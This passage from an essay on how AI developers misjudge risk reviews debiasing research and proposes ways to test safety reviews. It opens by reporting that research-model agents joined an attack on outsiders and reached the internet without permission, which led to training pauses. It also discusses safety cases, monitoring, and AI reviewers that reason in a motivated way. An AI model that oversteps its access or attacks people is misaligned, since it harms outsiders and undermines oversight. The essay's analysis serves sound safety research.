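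On July 25, five days after recognizing its agents' role in the attack, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. In August, it announced that it had paused part of the training of Astra, its next major model, for two weeks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company also put its largest planned training run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI moved staff to safety work and said the cost and delay to its research were significant.

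According to the blogger thezvi, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the reason was "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models. To keep to the schedule, Altman could have blamed the test environment, which did have flaws, but he accepted the reading that was worse for the company. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by a commentator who is often critical of AI companies, praised OpenAI for taking a misaligned internal model offline until it had built new safeguards. Kahn (2026) noted that Anthropic also paused some of its training at about this time.

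These pauses came after a public disaster, though, when the evidence was hard to dispute and continuing had more downsides for the companies. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for a slowdown. A company that pauses under those conditions may have changed its estimate of the danger, or it may only be responding to its staff and the public.

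The September pause is more informative because it followed a smaller event. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026) adds that OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Training had continued after staff saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but a similar observation four months later led to the 11-day pause.

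Honest learning could account for the whole difference. Suppose that in May the staff saw a 5% chance that unauthorized internet access was a sign of a dangerous tendency. They expected 30% of such episodes to lead to an attack on an outsider if the tendency existed, and 1% if it didn't. They would then put the risk from any one episode at about 2.5%. After seeing one attack, they should raise the chance of a dangerous tendency to 61% and the risk from the next episode to about 19%. A risk that seemed tolerable in May would look intolerable in September, even to people who reasoned without bias both times.

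The same change could have happened without any new beliefs about the model. By September, OpenAI had new monitoring and new rules for reporting incidents, so news of the breach was more likely to reach someone who could stop the training. That person also knew that a second attack would do far more damage to the company than the first. The staff's estimate, in May, of the danger would distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI has not published one.

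## Tests of ways to reduce bias

Incident records seldom show why staff judged risks as they did, but a remedy that works can offer a clue. If people judge more accurately after arguing against their own view, one-sided thinking was probably part of the problem. This evidence is imperfect because a remedy can help without correcting the original cause. For example, a method that simply lowers everyone's confidence will seem to work in an overconfident group, but it will harm the judgment of a group that wasn't overconfident.

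### Arguing against one's own view

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one supporting each side. People in this position usually rate the study that agrees with them as better research. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The question corrected the bias much better than the instruction to be fair. A second experiment, on first impressions of someone's personality, had the same result. The two experiments together had only 150 participants.

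The people who were told to be fair presumably tried to be, so they probably didn't notice that they were being unfair. A team reviewing an alarming test could also ask whether it would have doubted the test if the model had passed.

In a mock lawsuit that Babcock and colleagues ran in 1997, some students had to list the weaknesses in their own case before they negotiated. The gap between the two sides' guesses about the judge's award was $4,674 with this exercise, compared with $21,783 without it, and 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35%. In a study by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, car experts valued a used car after hearing someone else's figure. The figure influenced them less if they had first listed arguments against it.

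*Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) tested whether asking people why they might fail reduces their overconfidence. The participants were 481 American lawyers with real cases due for trial within a year. Each lawyer named the least they would count as a win and estimated the probability of achieving it. Before giving their estimates, 212 of them were asked for reasons they might fail. This made no difference to the estimates, which averaged 64.3% in both groups. The lawyers achieved their goals in about 57% of cases.

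The lawyers may not have tried very hard, since 18 of the 212 wouldn't name a single reason and many others named only one. But a lawyer who has worked on a case for months probably already knows its weaknesses, whereas the students had only just read theirs. If so, the lawyers' overconfidence came from something else, such as a habit of sounding sure in front of clients, and reminding them of the weaknesses would not remove it. An engineer who has spent a year on a model may be more like the lawyers than the students.

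### Answering to someone with unknown views

Having to justify a judgment can also improve it, but only under some conditions. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded from a review of the research that people think most self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who know the audience's views tend to shift their opinions towards them, and people who have already committed to an opinion tend to look for better ways to defend it.

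Larger prizes for accuracy did not reduce bias in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments with striped patterns. Unlike a prize, an unknown audience gives people a specific task, which is to work out what a critic might say.

People inside a company usually know what their audience thinks, as an engineer does when reporting to a vice president with a launch date. *Do the Right Thing* used a simulated meeting with real staff from several advertising agencies and found that accountability could lead managers to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, even if it wasn't the most accurate. The National Academies, writing about intelligence agencies after the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, warned that accountability is not a complete solution and called for carefully controlled field trials.

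An AI company could get closer to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions by choosing each reviewer at random from a pool of enthusiasts and skeptics, and naming the reviewer only after the engineer has submitted an assessment. The engineer would need to know before opening the logs that the reviewer would be chosen at random.

### Imagining that the project has failed

In a premortem, team members assume that their project has failed and write down why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, recommended premortems mainly to make it safe for people with doubts to speak up while the plan can still change.

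Klein cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened. Klein wrote that imagining this improves people's ability to identify reasons correctly. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that Mitchell and colleagues counted the reasons and didn't assess their quality.

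The best test of quality comes from Gallop and Bischoff (2016). They gave 101 experienced program managers and engineers a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming, and a panel that didn't know which method each team had used scored the results. According to Collins, the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they were better at spotting the surprises that had occurred in the real project on which the exercise was based. The result is encouraging, but the sample was small, with at most 25 teams.

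It is less clear that people act on what they find. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people, who did tasks such as predicting basketball results or setting themselves a health goal. The premortem lowered their confidence, but they blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their chances. Similarly, only about 3% of the first reasons the lawyers gave concerned either lawyer's skill or preparation. A team at an AI company might likewise write "a user finds a way around the safeguards" and leave out "we misread the shutdown test".

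*Improving Planning*, a thesis, compared methods in field exercises with 52 Army cadets. Teams committed fewer fouls after a premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why, than after a standard military review. In a second experiment, though, people who only considered the worst case came up with about as many reasons for failure as those who did a premortem, so pretending that the plan has failed may not be the part that matters.

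Organizations have also used premortems on real work. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US government energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and judged them very effective at identifying risks. It's hard to know what the same teams would have found without them. In the US government, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) ran premortems quietly, within a trusted group and with no written record, partly because a leak could have undermined support for the plan. An AI company that fears lawsuits also has a reason to keep no record, which would prevent anyone from checking later which risks its staff foresaw.

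Premortems would be more informative about why teams overlook risks if each member handed in a private list of worries before the session. If the risks raised in the session were already on those lists, members had not been speaking up about them, and if they weren't, imagining failure helped members see new risks.

### Forecasting from past cases

Reference class forecasting, the usual remedy for the planning fallacy, starts from how long similar projects took. Suppose a team expects to fix a model's troubling behavior in three weeks, and the release is in four. The team's last ten fixes took 1, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2, 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 times as long as it had forecast. The median is 2, so the best estimate is six weeks. Eight of the ten fixes took no more than three times the forecast, so the team has an 80% chance of finishing within nine weeks. Only three ran close enough to forecast to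 meet a four-week release, so the chance of being ready is about 30%.

The method leaves room for motivated reasoning in the choice of cases. If the team excludes the three slowest fixes because a server broke or a colleague was ill, the best estimate falls to four and a half weeks and the chance of meeting the release rises to 43%. The team can nearly always find a true reason why a fix was slow, so it should choose the cases before looking at how long they took.

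In Buehler and colleagues' experiments, students who connected their past experience to the current task stopped being too optimistic, which suggests that neglect of the past was a cause. Doubling a forecast reveals much less about the cause, because it corrects the date equally well whether the team fooled itself, lied to get approval, or won the job with the lowest estimate. British Treasury guidance since 2003 has been to add an explicit allowance for optimism, but planners who know that someone will double their figure can halve it first. *Planning 101*, a guide on the forum LessWrong, notes that a list of past cases can also show where earlier projects got stuck.

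Past cases help much less in judging the risk of rare disasters. A company that has released 30 models without a catastrophe has some evidence that the risk is low, but if each release had carried a 5% risk, there would still have been a 21% chance of no catastrophe in all 30.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Disclosing a conflict of interest is the cheapest of these remedies, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Advisers who were paid for high guesses gave higher advice when the guesser knew about the payment. Guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not enough, and they did worse than guessers who hadn't been told.

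The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or felt free to exaggerate because the guesser had been warned. Both explanations assume deliberate exaggeration, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who sincerely believe their own biased estimates, as Moore and colleagues' agents seemed to. Disclosure doesn't change such a belief, so readers have to correct for it themselves. A reader who learns that a safety report's writers own shares in the company still doesn't know how many percentage points to add to the risk.

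Disclosure works better if people can avoid the conflict of interest. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could turn down a conflict were more likely to do so if they had to disclose it. An AI company's employees can't easily give up their shares, but the company could ask people who hold none to do some of the reviewing.

### Safety cases and people paid to attack them

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, argue that writing one is a form of motivated reasoning, because the developers' task is to make the best case that the system is safe rather than to find out whether it is. For example, they might test a model's hacking skills on tasks that happen not to reveal the dangerous ones, without intending to mislead.

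Small errors of this kind add up, because a safety case can fail at any of its steps. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a fragment of a safety case with seven independent parts needs 99.3% confidence in each part to give 95% confidence in the whole (0.993^7 is about 0.95). If each part warrants only 97% confidence, the whole warrants only 81%. A reviewer who checked the parts one at a time might think the difference between 99.3% and 97% too small to matter.

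Barrett and colleagues propose that developers make the strongest case they can and that challengers try to break it. The developers first attack their own argument, using premortems and a checklist of biases. Then colleagues who didn't help write it look for flaws, and finally outsiders do. The developers revise the case after each round. The challengers will be biased too, but in the opposite direction, so Barrett and colleagues expect the two biases to cancel out or at least to correct each other substantially. They compare this to a court, where nobody expects the defense lawyer to be impartial. They also cite an outside review of a missile defense system that found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved attributed the finding to the reviewers' different mindset, in particular their lack of a strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

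Opposing biases do not necessarily cancel out. In a study by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, lawyers for plaintiffs in civil cases overestimated their chances by 13.5 percentage points, and lawyers for defendants by only 2.5. A judge who took the midpoint between two such lawyers' estimates would still overestimate the plaintiff's chances by 5.5 points. The comparison is rough because the lawyers worked on different cases and set their own goals, but there is no reason to expect equal and opposite errors at an AI company either.

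The two sides are also less evenly matched there than in court. The developers choose which tests to run and know the system far better than a challenger, who may see only what they hand over. An executive with a launch date makes the decision instead of a judge. Outside challengers may depend on the company for future access, and the METR and Redwood investigators acknowledged this pressure after the Hugging Face attack. If both sides assume, for instance, that a test environment is sealed, neither will question it.

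I would expect these problems to matter most when the two sides are arguing about a judgment that nobody can test.

If a challenger discovers that the hacking tasks were too hard, the flaw is real whatever the challenger's motives, and the developers can rerun the test with easier tasks. Google DeepMind's team did much the same when it rewrote the shutdown prompt. The proposal is therefore better suited to finding checkable flaws than to averaging two opinions.

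### AI reviewers

An AI model might be useful for challenging developers' risk judgments because it owns no shares and has no career to protect. Barrett and colleagues tried something similar when they prompted 50 copies of a small OpenAI model, each playing a different expert, to estimate how likely various flaws in a safety case were. The resulting estimate of the chance that evaluators would bias their tasks under pressure was 66%, and it changed by only about four points when the researchers repeated the exercise. The estimate is reproducible but could still be wrong, because copies of one model can all make the same mistake.

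Two studies from 2026 looked for such mistakes. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail, in 60 situations such as taking an exam. They scored each model by

skew = chance of success + chance of failure − 100

and called a positive score optimistic. Fourteen models scored above zero, and two of Anthropic's scored below it.

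But the formula treats success and failure alike. A model that answers 60% to both questions scores +20, although it has overrated failure as much as success. A positive score therefore shows that a model tends to overrate whichever outcome the question names, which isn't the same as optimism. This tendency is still a problem in a reviewer, because whoever words the question can influence the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored +10, so it might put the chance that a system is safe at 65% and the chance that it is unsafe at 45%. Warning the model about optimism lowered its score by only about a third. Training after the initial stage also shifted the scores, up in one family of models and down in another, so a developer could unintentionally change its own reviewer's answers.

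*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tested four AI agents on a task closer to reviewing a log. The agents analyzed 20,000 invented health records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer, which it did in these records. The correct analysis showed this, but a faulty one that adjusted for things measured after the exposure tended to hide it. The data were the same in every run, but Yang told the agents that the exposure was alcohol in some runs and a Covid vaccine in others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 settled on the faulty analysis in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccine runs.

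The agents might have had honest reasons to analyze vaccines and alcohol differently, so Yang also made records in which the exposure was harmless and the faulty analysis produced a false alarm. With these records, two of the agents sometimes chose the faulty analysis for alcohol but never for the vaccine, which suggests they picked the method partly by the answer it gave. Yang calls this motivated reasoning, although here the term means favoring what the agent already believed and doesn't require the agent to want a particular answer. The problem isn't inevitable, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never settled on the faulty analysis with either set of records. Clearer instructions reduced the gap between alcohol and vaccine conclusions for another agent, GLM-5.2, from 88 percentage points to 54.

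Neither study asked a model to judge another model's safety, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Still, the studies suggest that an AI reviewer's preconceptions can affect how it reads a log. A company can measure this effect by removing the developer's name from a log, or by giving the reviewer the same log a hundred times under different names. It can't run the repeated test on an engineer, who would remember the first reading. If a company uses its own model as the reviewer, the model may share the flaw it is looking for.

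### Trials with real stakes

Of the remedies tried on professionals, only asking lawyers to list reasons was tested with both real stakes and a comparison group, and it failed. The premortems at Savannah River and in the US government concerned real decisions, as do the British allowances for optimism, but none of these had a comparison group. The engineers in the torpedo study, the car experts and the advertising staff were doing exercises rather than making real decisions.

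None of these trials took place inside an AI company. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest remedies that AI developers could adopt, such as having teams document several potential risks before choosing which safety work to do, but their paper is a review, and they call for others to run the tests. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed its monitoring and its rules for stopping a run. Because it made these changes together, just after a public disaster, we couldn't tell from a better record afterwards which of them had helped.

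A company could run a trial using models in which it had planted a fault. It would mix their test logs with logs from sound models and randomly assign each log to ordinary review or review with a challenger. Suppose ordinary reviewers dismiss 30% of the real faults and adding a challenger cuts that to 15%. With 100 faulty logs in each group, the trial would have about a 75% chance of detecting the difference. The sound models matter as much as the faulty ones because they show how often challengers raise false alarms. Without them, a challenger who objected to every log would appear to perform perfectly.

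Reviewers would know that some faults were planted, and might look harder than they do before a real launch. To check for this, the company could also have staff write down forecasts about real models, then score those forecasts later. It shouldn't rely on staff to remember what they predicted. When Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues called the lawyers back after their cases had ended, the lawyers said they had achieved their goals in 66% of the cases, nine percentage points more than their original answers supported.
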